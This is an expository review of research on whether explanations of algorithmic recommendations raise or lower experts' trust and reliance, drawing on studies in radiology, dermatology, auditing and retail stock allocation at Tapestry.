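# Do explanations of algorithmic recommendations raise or lower domain experts' trust?

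## What an explained recommendation is and how trust in it is measured

Doctors, loan officers, retail planners and other professionals often see an algorithm's proposed answer before they make a decision. Researchers call that answer a recommendation, or advice, because the person still decides. Designers can add an explanation, meaning anything that shows why the algorithm gave its answer, usually in the hope that people will trust the system more. Researchers disagree about whether explanations have that effect on domain experts, meaning people with professional training or long practice in the task.

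Take a case from radiology. A 59-year-old woman came to an emergency department after four days of pain and inflammation in her right eye, which had been blind for several years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, more masses in the liver, swollen lymph nodes and abnormal bone in the spine. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave this case and nineteen others to 101 American radiologists. Some of them worked unaided. The rest saw output from GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced. One group read a short answer: metastatic cancer, probably starting in the right eye. Another group read a chain-of-thought explanation, which is written step-by-step reasoning, leading to much the same diagnosis, a melanoma of the eye that had spread. The steps were that long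 blindness points to an old disease in the eye, that melanoma there can travel to other organs, and that the masses elsewhere fit this picture. (A third group saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses.)

On one view, a doubtful radiologist who reads the reasons becomes more willing to accept the diagnosis, because she can follow the steps and they agree with what she knows. On the rival view, the reasons give her something to find fault with. For example, one point in GPT-4's explanation is headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the case notes give no laboratory result. They record only that surgeons removed the eye to relieve symptoms and obtain tissue. A careful reader could notice this and begin to doubt the diagnosis too, although it is right. On a third view, good reasons should raise her trust in a right answer and lower it in a wrong one.

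### Kinds of explanation

A very common kind of explanation lists the factors that most influenced the recommendation. A program that predicts a student will drop out might list failed exams, low grades and unpaid tuition. A heat map does something similar for images by colouring the regions that most influenced the answer. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, laid such maps over X-rays of hands, elbows and shoulders, with the most important areas shown whitest. An explanation by similar cases might show a photograph of a mole beside earlier moles that the system classed the same way. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the result, for instance that the bank's software would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £3,000 more. A confidence score gives the probability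 that the answer is right, such as 87% for pneumonia. Written reasons, as in the eye case, set out an argument in ordinary language.

Researchers disagree about whether a confidence score counts as an explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024) count it as one in their review of ten studies, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*. Haag (2026) leaves it out of a table of the main types in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. This matters a little for the dispute over trust, because a score of 60% gives an expert a reason to be cautious but no argument to evaluate.

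Most of these examples are local explanations, which concern one recommendation, whereas a global explanation describes how the whole model works. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, tested a global explanation on British general practitioners, who estimated patients' risk of bowel cancer with help from a risk calculator called QCancer. Before the first patient, half of the doctors read about the study of 2.5 million people that the calculator came from, what its estimates meant and how accurate it was. Such a description may well change a doctor's general opinion of the tool, but it does not help her judge whether the estimate for a particular patient is wrong.

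An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful to how the answer was produced. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) deliberately created an extreme example in *Not All Trust is the Same*. Their 300 online participants judged which university students were likely to drop out, with advice from what looked like an AI system but had no model behind it. The researchers had fixed the fifteen answers in advance, four of them wrong, and a rule-based program picked the three facts about each student that best matched the answer. This is a reasonable shortcut for studying how people react, but the sensible-looking reasons participants read had played no part in producing the advice. The same problem may arise when language models are used in practice. Spitzer and colleagues concede that a model's explanation may be unfaithful to its decision, in which case it is of little help to a doctor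 who wants to check the reasoning.

An explanation's accuracy also does not determine whether the advice is correct. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment with medical images, includes correct advice with error-filled explanations and wrong advice with correct explanations. A text can accurately describe every visible feature of an X-ray and still accompany the wrong diagnosis. In the experiment, correct explanations of this kind led people to agree with the wrong advice.

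### Stated trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

The word "trust" covers both an attitude and a behaviour, and much of the confusion in this literature comes from failing to distinguish them. Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system, usually on a rating scale. Reliance is how often, or how far, they follow its recommendations. The two can differ, since someone may follow the advice of a bank adviser they dislike because they conclude it is the best option available, or override a system they think highly of because a particular answer looks wrong.

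Most of the clinician studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed measured trust with rating scales. But ratings are a poor measure of behaviour. Spillner and colleagues found only a weak correlation between what participants said about the system and how often they agreed with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (0.425) between people's self-reported reliance and their tendency to follow the advice. That correlation accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Most of the rest is due to other factors, perhaps self-confidence or the perceived risk of the decision.

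The two measures can give different results for the same explanation. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half saw only a program's advice, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced it. Average trust on a seven-point questionnaire scale was nearly the same in both groups, at 4.45 without the highlighted words and 4.40 with them. But among people whose first answer was wrong and who then received correct advice, 29.6% of those without the highlighted words switched to the right answer, compared with 38.9% of those who saw them.

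Appropriate reliance means following right recommendations and overriding wrong ones. Following a wrong recommendation is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Habitual over-reliance is called automation bias, a standing tendency to defer to the machine. Habitual under-reliance is called algorithm aversion, which in the loose sense is a general reluctance to use algorithms. In the early experiments, as *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) recounts, aversion had a narrower meaning. People marked down an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even when it went on outperforming the human alternative. Other experiments found the reverse, algorithm appreciation, in which lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. Automation bias, aversion and appreciation are all patterns over many decisions, so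 a doctor who rejects one recommendation has not thereby shown aversion, since the recommendation may have been wrong.

### The judge-adviser experiment

To see what advice does to a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. The judge-adviser experiment gets at this in three steps. The participant (the "judge") makes a first estimate, then sees the advice, then gives a final estimate. From the three numbers the researcher calculates the weight on advice:

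weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a retail planner expects to sell 100 units of a product next week. The algorithm recommends 140, and she settles on 120. She has moved 20 units out of a possible 40, so the weight is 20/40 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. If the algorithm had also predicted 100, the denominator would be zero and the case would be excluded.

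Suppose the planner sees the same recommendation with an explanation, and her final estimate is 110. The weight falls to 10/40 = 0.25. By this measure the explanation has halved the influence of the advice, which a supporter of the fault-finding view might cite as evidence. Whether the planner did better depends on actual sales. If the shop sells 105 units, her estimate of 110 misses by 5, whereas 120 would have missed by 15. If it sells 140, she misses by 30 instead of 20. The lower weight improves her estimate if sales are below 115, the midpoint between the two final estimates, and worsens it if they are above.

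People usually move less than halfway toward the advice they receive. In an early experiment described by Pálfi and colleagues, participants estimated the number of infected cattle in Britain from a coloured map and then saw other people's estimates, which they mostly gave a weight between 0.2 and 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, participants shifted 32% of the way when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. These shifts are often too small, because averaging two independent estimates is generally more accurate than using either one if both sources are about equally good, and an algorithm with a better record than the judge deserves more than half the weight. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration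 of advice in decision-making*, participants adjusted sensibly to better and worse advisers but still favoured their own judgement without good cause, and missed an average of 13% in possible accuracy gains.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats an older warning that the average weight people give to advice may hide a mixture of strategies. If half of a group of planners ignore the advice and half adopt it completely, the mean weight is 0.5, the same as if every planner had weighted the advice and their own judgement equally. An explanation that led some compromising planners to adopt the advice completely and others to ignore it could therefore leave the mean unchanged.

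Asking for a first estimate may itself change what people do. Spillner and colleagues compared participants who committed to an answer before seeing the advice with others who saw it at once. In their task, committing first increased over-reliance, which it was meant to reduce, and explanations raised stated trust only among people who had committed first. By contrast, in an earlier study they cite, veterinary radiologists who gave their own reading first agreed with the AI less. Findings from the judge-adviser design therefore apply most directly to workplaces where experts form an opinion before seeing the advice, and in many workplaces they do not.

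### Measuring appropriate reliance in diagnosis

A radiologist who receives advice on a diagnosis either keeps her first answer or changes it, so researchers count cases instead of measuring how far she moves toward the advice. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases in which her first answer and the advice differ and one of the two is right, because when the two agree, nobody can tell whether she relied on the advice or on her own judgment. Four outcomes are possible, since she can keep her answer or switch to the advice, and either choice can be right or wrong.

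| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate override |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Two rates follow from the table. The rate of switching to right advice, known in the literature as "relative AI reliance", is the number of appropriate switches divided by all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice. The rate of keeping a right answer, known as "relative self-reliance", is the number of appropriate overrides divided by all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice. An expert with perfect judgement about advice would score 1 on both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) examined 22 experiments and found that about half used these rates or close relatives. A similar number used an older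 method, which checks only whether the final decision follows right advice and departs from wrong advice, and so credits the adviser with answers the person already had.

An invented example shows why both rates are necessary. A radiologist reads a series of scans with algorithmic advice. In 20 scans her first answer is wrong and the advice is right, and in 10 her first answer is right and the advice is wrong. Without explanations, she switches in 12 of the 20 (60%) and keeps her answer in 7 of the 10 (70%), so she is right on 19 of the 30. With explanations, she switches in 16 (80%) but keeps her answer in only 5 (50%), so she is right on 21. The explanations improve her overall accuracy but also make her more likely to follow wrong advice. If the advice were instead right in 10 of these scans and wrong in 20, the same percentages would give her 20 right answers without explanations and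 18 with them.

Real explanations do produce this pattern. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw similar cases switched to right advice more often than those who saw influential factors, but kept their own right answers less often than those who saw no explanation. A single score for appropriate reliance can hide this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance, and the effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The overall score can rise this much if people become slightly more willing to follow any advice, provided that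 the adviser is right often enough.

In the hotel-review experiment, the rate of switching to right advice rose, while the rate of keeping a right answer did not change significantly (71.9% to 69.5%). This result favours explanations, but the recommendations were wrong unusually often. The program was right 86% of the time in general, but Schemmer and colleagues picked the reviews so that half of its recommendations were wrong, to get enough cases of each sort. Few workplaces would keep using a program that was wrong half the time, so the percentages are better evidence of a difference between the groups than of what would happen on the job.

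### What to compare, and with whom

Comparing experts who receive an explained recommendation with experts who receive no help doesn't separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the explanation. Separating them requires a prediction-only condition, in which a group sees the same recommendations without the explanations. Haag makes the two comparisons separately in a meta-analysis of experiments on classification tasks. People with explained recommendations did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people who saw the recommendations alone.

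To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study has to give the same recommendations with and without it. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube and colleagues, 2023), physicians reviewed eight chest X-rays with written findings and a diagnosis, and the explanations differed only in whether marks on the image showed where the problem was. Because all of the advice was correct, the experiment could not show whether marks also make physicians easier to mislead.

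The eye-tumour study is encouraging for explanations but does not isolate their effect, because each style of output came from a different instruction to GPT-4 and the diagnoses changed with the style. The short answers were right in 15 of the 20 cases and the chain-of-thought answers in 16. Radiologists who read the chain-of-thought explanations were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who read the short answers, but part of that gain may come from the better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which every style was equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with chain-of-thought and 89.6% with short answers, and the benefit was no longer significant. They note that this excludes the cases where the model's help made the most difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured chain-of-thought. The short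 answers also included a sentence or two of justification, so they were not a strict prediction-only condition.

All twelve radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' study saw the X-ray, then the heat map, then the AI's diagnosis, so there was no condition without the map. They rated their trust after the map and again after the diagnosis, and said whether the AI would have changed their minds. This gives useful information about how experts react to a heat map they disagree with, but not about how they would have treated the diagnosis without seeing the map.

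The choice of participants limits the evidence even more. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Crowd workers are cheap and plentiful, and they can show how people in general respond to what they see on a screen. But a person who knows nothing about fake reviews has little basis for checking an explanation, and in the hotel-review study a correct answer earned twelve cents. A radiologist can check an explanation against years of training, and a mistake can harm a patient.

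No fixed correction will turn a result about crowd workers into one about doctors or retail planners, because professionals can give advice either less or more weight than lay people do. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and that this made them less accurate. The general practitioners in the cancer-risk study, however, gave the calculator about as much weight as their own judgement, which is more than students give to advice in most such experiments.

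## The case that explanations build experts' trust

The case that explanations build trust starts from the fact that professionals answer for their decisions. Suppose a dermatologist thinks a dark patch on a patient's back is a harmless mole, but a program diagnoses melanoma. With only the diagnosis to go on, she can either defer to a program she can't question or ignore it. Supporters of explanations expect a conscientious doctor to ignore it fairly often. A neural network can pick up on anything that tends to accompany a diagnosis in its training images, including rulers and the marks surgeons draw on the skin. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, argue that doctors who know this are right to be cautious about a program whose reasoning they can't follow.

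Supporters of this view don't have to defend every kind of explanation. A heat map shows where the program found something important but not what it found. If the map highlights the lower left of a lesion and the dermatologist sees a suspicious feature there, she will assume that the program responded to that feature, though she can't be sure. Chanda and colleagues want explanations that name the feature as well as show its location, in terms dermatologists already use. Supporters say an expert given such reasons will rightly trust a good program more.

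### Checking the reasons

Experts can often check the reason for a recommendation when they have no way to check the recommendation itself. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, observed this with five psychologists who screen applicants for an internet therapy clinic in Denmark. The program read an applicant's questionnaires and gave probabilities for four treatments, with bars showing which answers counted for and against each one. One fictional applicant was afraid of bridges and heights, but all his questionnaire totals were low, and the psychologists, who normally go by the totals, found him hard to place. The program proposed treatment for a specific phobia, mainly because he had reported having one in answer to a background question. Several psychologists had missed that answer. Once they saw the explanation,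 they could confirm that answer in his record, and one said the proposal made sense.

This example supports the view about as well as any example could, because the psychologists' trust rested on a fact they could verify in seconds. Checking can also turn up problems. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that estimates the risk of a patient's heart failure suddenly getting worse. One explanation listed changes in blood values that would have lowered the estimate, including a rise in haemoglobin. A cardiologist warned that this might prompt someone to order a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. Supporters of the view can accept such objections, since they expect trust to grow only when experts check the reasons and find them sound.

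### Reasons the expert shares

Two doctors can agree on a diagnosis by luck, particularly if there are only two diagnoses to choose from. They are less likely to agree by luck on both the diagnosis and the reasons for it. So when a program cites the evidence that an expert would have cited, she learns something about its general competence, and she may carry that opinion over to cases where she is less sure of herself.

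Clinicians do seem to trust a system more when it agrees with their own judgement. Ten of the 15 people whom Haas and colleagues interviewed said that a bar chart of the most influential blood values fitted their clinical experience. One cardiologist would have picked the same leading factor, a blood marker of heart strain, at first glance. A Danish psychologist trusted the screening program more "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me". Kelly and colleagues also found that once the psychologists had decided that the program's reasoning resembled a screener's, a disagreement made them stop and compare reasons but did not end their trust. Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 studies of trust in medical AI in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*. In one of those studies, ear, nose and throat specialists said that a trustworthy system would agree with their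 own judgement and with expert analysis.

Familiar reasons have drawbacks, though. Ten of the 15 people in the German interviews found another explanation, a short rule that mentioned only two blood values, too simple to be very useful. The internist already knew the rule and saw no point in having a machine repeat it. The psychologist who trusted the program for agreeing went on to wonder whether both might be wrong.

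### Reasons to give to other people

A doctor who follows a program's advice may later have to justify the decision to the patient, to a colleague who takes over the case, or to a court if things go badly. It is a weak answer to say that the computer recommended it. An explanation gives her reasons to pass on, and if she overrides the program, she can say which of those reasons she rejected and why. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (2026) makes this point about the nurses who decide how urgently each patient in an emergency department needs care. They remain responsible for the decision, whether they accept the program's category or override it. European law also supports explanations. Under the EU's AI Act, as Haas and colleagues recount, high-risk systems, which often include medical ones, must meet stricter transparency rules so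 that users can interpret the output correctly and intervene.

This mechanism could work even on an expert whose opinion of the program has not changed. She may already have been inclined to follow the advice but held back because she could not have defended doing so. The explanation would then change how much she relies on the program but not how much she says she trusts it.

Twelve of the 15 German interviewees spoke favourably of the bar chart as something they could act on or use with patients and colleagues. But an explanation that satisfies a colleague may not help a patient. One cardiologist said that patients do not need laboratory numbers and want to know whether they will get better or worse. Members of the public surveyed in Singapore for *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025) put the highest value on advice that can be explained the way a doctor's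 can. The legal part of the argument rests on plausible reasoning, since none of these studies followed a disputed decision into court.

### The argument in the age of expert systems

Designers made this case long before neural networks entered medicine. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that advised on treating serious infections. It applied if-then rules drawn from specialists' knowledge and could display the rules behind its advice. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, and Edward Shortliffe, who had led its development, wanted to know what physicians would demand of a computer consultant.

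Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians. Eighty-five had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and the other 61 came from a random sample of 149 physicians connected with the medical school. They rated fifteen possible demands of a system from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The demand that it be able to explain its decisions scored highest, at 1.42, ahead of the demand that it be portable and available at any time (1.14). The demand that it never make a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

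The ratings don't fully support that conclusion. A physician who doesn't insist on perfection may still care a great deal about accuracy, and respondents never had to choose between an accurate program without reasons and a less accurate one with them. The questionnaire measured what physicians expected to want from systems that most of them had never used. It also only moderately supports the idea that experts want a program to reason as they do, since the demand that it simulate physicians' thought processes scored 0.64, less than half as high as the demand for explanations. When those who took the course filled in the questionnaire again, their demands had risen, but the number of computer applications they found acceptable had barely changed.

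An experiment with auditors came closer to showing an effect. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had twenty practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system and measured how three types of explanation changed the auditors' belief in its conclusions. Suppose such a system concludes that a company has set aside too little money to cover customers' unpaid bills. A trace lists the steps that led to that conclusion, for example that overdue accounts rose while the reserve stayed flat. A justification gives the reason those facts support the conclusion, perhaps that customers who are months late often never pay. A strategy explanation describes the overall plan, such as checking the reserve against past losses before looking at individual customers.

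In Ye and Johnson's study, explanations made the advice more acceptable to auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This fits the checking mechanism quite well, because an auditor can test a justification against what she knows about business, whereas a trace mainly shows what the program did. The study is small and old, and it concerned programs with hand-written rules. It also measured acceptance, so a persuasive argument for a wrong conclusion would count as a success. Ye and Johnson expected the result to carry over to other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Experts in those fields are also the slowest to discover that a convincing reason has misled them.

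### Melanoma diagnosis with and without reasons

Chanda and colleagues built a modern system on the same principle. Fourteen dermatologists marked the features that supported the known diagnoses of 3,611 skin images, choosing from a list of established signs such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a lesion. The researchers trained a neural network to find these features, and it reports a melanoma when it detects at least two signs of one. Its explanation names the features in words and outlines them on the image. Because the network computes its diagnosis from the features, the explanation is more likely to be faithful than one added afterwards.

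In the experiment, 116 clinicians distinguished melanomas from harmless moles in three phases. They worked alone in the first, saw the system's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with an explanation in the third. They also rated their confidence in their own diagnosis and their trust in the system's. The bottom two rows of the table are averages of the figures for cases in which the system was more certain and those in which it was less certain.

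| | Alone | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (averaged over melanomas and moles) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence score | – | about 7.5 | about 7.8 |
| Trust score | – | about 6.7 | about 7.0 |

The system's diagnosis clearly improved the clinicians' accuracy, by about six percentage points. Adding an explanation improved it by less than one more point, which could easily be chance. The explanation raised the clinicians' stated trust and confidence, and led to a small but statistically significant increase in their agreement with the system. Their agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by nearly five points, but the uncertainty range runs from a fall of about one point to a rise of eleven.

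Chanda and colleagues report gains of 17.52% in trust and 12.25% in confidence, but the average scores in the table rose by only about 3.5%. The reported gains are larger probably because they average the percentage change for each image. This method counts a move from 4 to 8 as a 100% rise but a move from 8 to 4 as only a 50% fall, so ratings that merely fluctuate produce an apparent gain. Even part of the 3.5% rise may not be due to the explanations, because every participant saw the version with explanations last, when they were used to the system, and that version also showed how certain the system was.

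The researchers could test the shared-reasons idea directly because the clinicians had picked features from the same list when working alone. On a scale from 0 (no features in common) to 1 (identical features), the overlap between a clinician and the system averaged 0.27. Two clinicians looking at the same image overlapped by 0.28, so the system's reasons resembled a clinician's about as much as another clinician's did. When clinician and system agreed on the diagnosis, greater overlap went with slightly greater trust. The correlation was 0.087, which accounts for under 1% of the variation in trust. It was 0.23 for melanomas but slightly negative for harmless moles. The negative correlation may be because the system's most common reason for harmless moles was "melanoma simulator", a label that one of the fourteen dermatologists had used for most moles and that many participants did not accept.

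Trust averaged 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the system's diagnosis and 4.80 when they disagreed, a gap more than ten times the gain from explanations. Agreement may have raised trust, or trust may have led clinicians to agree. The correlation between trust and shared reasons covers only cases in which clinicians and the system already agreed, so it leaves out disagreements, the only cases in which the system's advice could correct a clinician's diagnosis.

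More recent evidence on accuracy is a little more favorable to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while a device tracked their eyes. They were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with a system that explained its diagnoses than with one that didn't, or about one more correct diagnosis in every 36. This time the difference was statistically significant.

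### What clinicians report about their own trust

The most emphatic support for this view comes from surveys of clinicians. In *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* (2026), 64% of doctors with intensive-care experience totally agreed that the treating physician must always be able to understand an AI's results, and another 23.1% rather agreed. In a 2022 study, Liu and colleagues surveyed 295 physicians at three hospitals in Taiwan. According to a description of the study by Rosenbacke and colleagues, physicians who found a system's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it and use it in practice.

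Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022) showed pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, several kinds of explanation for a program that measures what share of a tumour's cells are dividing. Their study, *The Explainability Paradox*, combined interviews with a survey. About 70% of participants agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, around 10% disagreed, and the rest were undecided. One part of the study had six people and the other had 25, so those who disagreed numbered two or three.

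None of this shows that explanations change decisions. The Taiwanese result is a correlation, and a physician who already likes a system may well judge it more explainable for that reason. Liu and colleagues, as quoted by Mertz and colleagues, also defined trust as a willingness to bear the effects of another's behaviour even without being able to monitor or control them. A doctor who checks every reason is monitoring the system, so she may value explanations highly and still trust the system little in this sense. The pathologists reported that their own attitude changed after they saw the explanations, but some may have said so out of politeness.

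Preferences for explanations also look different when people must give up accuracy to get them. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) discusses an earlier survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI to unexplained AI. The survey did not ask how much accuracy they would give up for it. When two citizens' juries weighed explanations against accuracy, the results were starkly different. The jurors were lay people, and physicians might choose differently because they have to answer for the decision, but a preference stated without that trade-off is weak evidence of how much physicians value explanations.

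The recent interviews have a similar limit. All 15 German heart professionals thought explanations made the tool more valuable, but each saw explanations of only one prediction from a prototype and had no patient to treat. The Danish psychologists reviewed four invented applicants. They would let the program send clear cases on to an interview but not reject anyone or make a diagnosis, and they wanted safeguards for suicidal applicants. They also asked for evidence of how often the program was right, which an explanation of a single case cannot provide.

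### Adoption before benefit

Defenders reasonably reply that a tool has to be used before it can help anyone. Chanda and colleagues argue that clinicians are more likely to follow advice they trust, so greater trust in their system should lead to wider adoption. Wider adoption could raise overall accuracy even if explanations do nothing for the accuracy of clinicians who already use the tool. In their study, clinicians scored 66.2% alone and 72.3% when they saw the system's diagnosis without an explanation. If, hypothetically, 30% of clinicians would use the tool without explanations and 60% would use it with them, adding explanations would raise average accuracy across the profession from 68.0% to 69.9%. An experiment that gives every participant the tool cannot detect a gain from wider adoption.

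The case still lacks evidence that explanations would increase use by nearly that much. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (2025), a review that treats explainability as a key factor in doctors' acceptance, cites an estimate that only 10% to 30% of doctors use AI in practice, so use could grow a lot. But *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* (2025), a national survey of academic physicians, found that only 144 of 795 had not adopted AI, so some groups may have much less room for growth. Of those 144, 58.3% cited an insufficient understanding of AI and 56.3% distrusted its accuracy. Explanations might improve understanding, although a training course might do as well, but addressing distrust of AI's accuracy requires test results.

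Other things build trust too. *How physicians embrace AI* (2026) found that ease of use affected physicians' trust more than any other factor it measured. Five of the German interviewees said trust grows slowly with continued use, which explanations can assist but not replace. If they are right, an explanation may matter most in the first weeks, when it persuades a doctor to keep using the tool long enough to learn how good it is.

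Testing that would mean following experts at work for months, which is difficult in medicine. Haas and colleagues point out that a system generally needs certification before doctors can try it on real patients, and to get certified, its makers must already have shown that it is transparent. Researchers therefore tend to measure intentions and ratings instead, and even on these measures explanations do not always raise trust. Only half of the ten clinician studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed reported a rise, and a field experiment in retail, where researchers could observe what professionals did with the advice, suggests the opposite effect.

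## The case that explanations prompt scrutiny and rejection

A retail planner who receives only a number from a program can accept or reject it, but she can't point to a mistake because she doesn't know how the program calculated it. An explanation gives her steps she can dispute, so on this view she will follow the advice less often than she would without one.

The argument is strongest when applied to experts. One bad reason may be enough to put a person off a recommendation, even if she finds the others tolerable. Suppose an explanation gives five reasons and a specialist has a 20% chance of objecting to each, independently of the rest. The chance that she objects to at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A novice who objects to only 2% of reasons will find fault with about one such explanation in ten. These invented figures exaggerate the danger, because real experts don't reject good advice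 over every minor objection, but they show how the same explanation could reassure a novice and put off a specialist.

Experts also have more grounds to dispute a recommendation, because they have information about the shop or the patient that the program lacks and usually a method of their own that has served them well. Some, like the experienced forecasters in *Algorithm Appreciation*, are reluctant to take an algorithm's advice from the start. Hood (2023) saw a similar reluctance in a controlled study of people working with AI agents. Experienced professionals were more accurate when the recommendations were more explainable, yet people who rated themselves as experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. So explanations can help professionals even if they remain reluctant to use the program.

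### Real errors, imagined errors and disappointment

An expert who rejects a recommendation after reading its explanation may have found a real error. For example, the explanation might help a planner notice that the recommended order is based on normal sales next week at a store that will be closed for repairs, so she cuts the order.

She may also wrongly believe she has found an error. She notices that one very busy week has pushed the forecast up, decides the week was a fluke and cuts the order, when the product was actually starting to catch on. She can't tell this mistake from a real discovery at the time, because in both cases she has a plausible story that the program seems to have missed.

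Or she may find no error but be disappointed. She had assumed the program did something clever, but it only computes an average she could have worked out on a calculator. The German internist who saw no point in having a machine repeat a familiar rule reacted similarly.

Useful and harmful overrides of a recommendation would look the same in a company's records. Only the later sales figures distinguish them, and retailers have those within weeks.

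### Product allocation at Tapestry

The best-known evidence for the rival view is a field experiment that DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran at Tapestry, a New York fashion company that then owned Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman. The participants were product allocators, who decide how many of each item to send to each store. If they send too few, the store loses sales, and if they send too many, stock sits there while another store runs short. The researchers described the experiment in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*.

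For half of the decisions, the allocators received recommendations from a simple rule, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. With hypothetical weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, from the latest week to the earliest, a store that sold 14 handbags last week and 6 in each of the two weeks before would get a forecast of 7 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 10. An allocator can check this in her head and see that last week's sales raised the forecast. If she thinks last week was a fluke, she can replace the 14 with a 6 and get a forecast of 6.

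For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used sixteen weeks of sales data and information on promotions and holidays. The model learned patterns from these data, and allocators could not trace how it reached a recommendation. Both algorithms made many recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgements.

The allocators accepted more recommendations from the model they couldn't understand, and they performed better with it. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

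To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten allocators, two managers and two developers of the algorithms. When the simple rule recommended something surprising, allocators tried to explain how the sales figures had produced the recommendation, and their explanations often persuaded them to overrule it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, which means rejecting an interpretable algorithm's recommendation because one overestimates how well one understands a complex process. In the handbag example, the allocator is right that last week's sales raised the forecast, but she may be wrong to think she also knows why last week was busy.

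The interviews produced a second explanation. Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model, and they apparently took this as a sign that the model was sound. People often look to their peers when they are unsure what to do, and DeStefano and colleagues call this case of it "social proofing the algorithm". They attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of colleagues' involvement and a model whose reasoning allocators could not examine.

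### What the Tapestry experiment compared

The experiment is valuable because professionals made real decisions with real stock. But no one saw the same recommendation both with and without reasons. The two halves of the experiment used different algorithms that drew on different data, so the result has several other possible explanations.

The simple rule took no account of promotions or holidays, so an allocator who sent extra stock before a holiday may have been correcting a real error. The machine-learning model already included holidays and needed no such correction. DeStefano and colleagues partly address this by comparing the algorithms at a similar level of performance, where overruling the simple rule still did harm. That is good evidence that many of the overrides were mistakes, but weaker evidence that allocators made them because they could see the rule, since two algorithms can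 be equally accurate on average and still make different kinds of errors. Any allocator would notice a rule that fails just before holidays, and she may then stop trusting it in ordinary weeks too.

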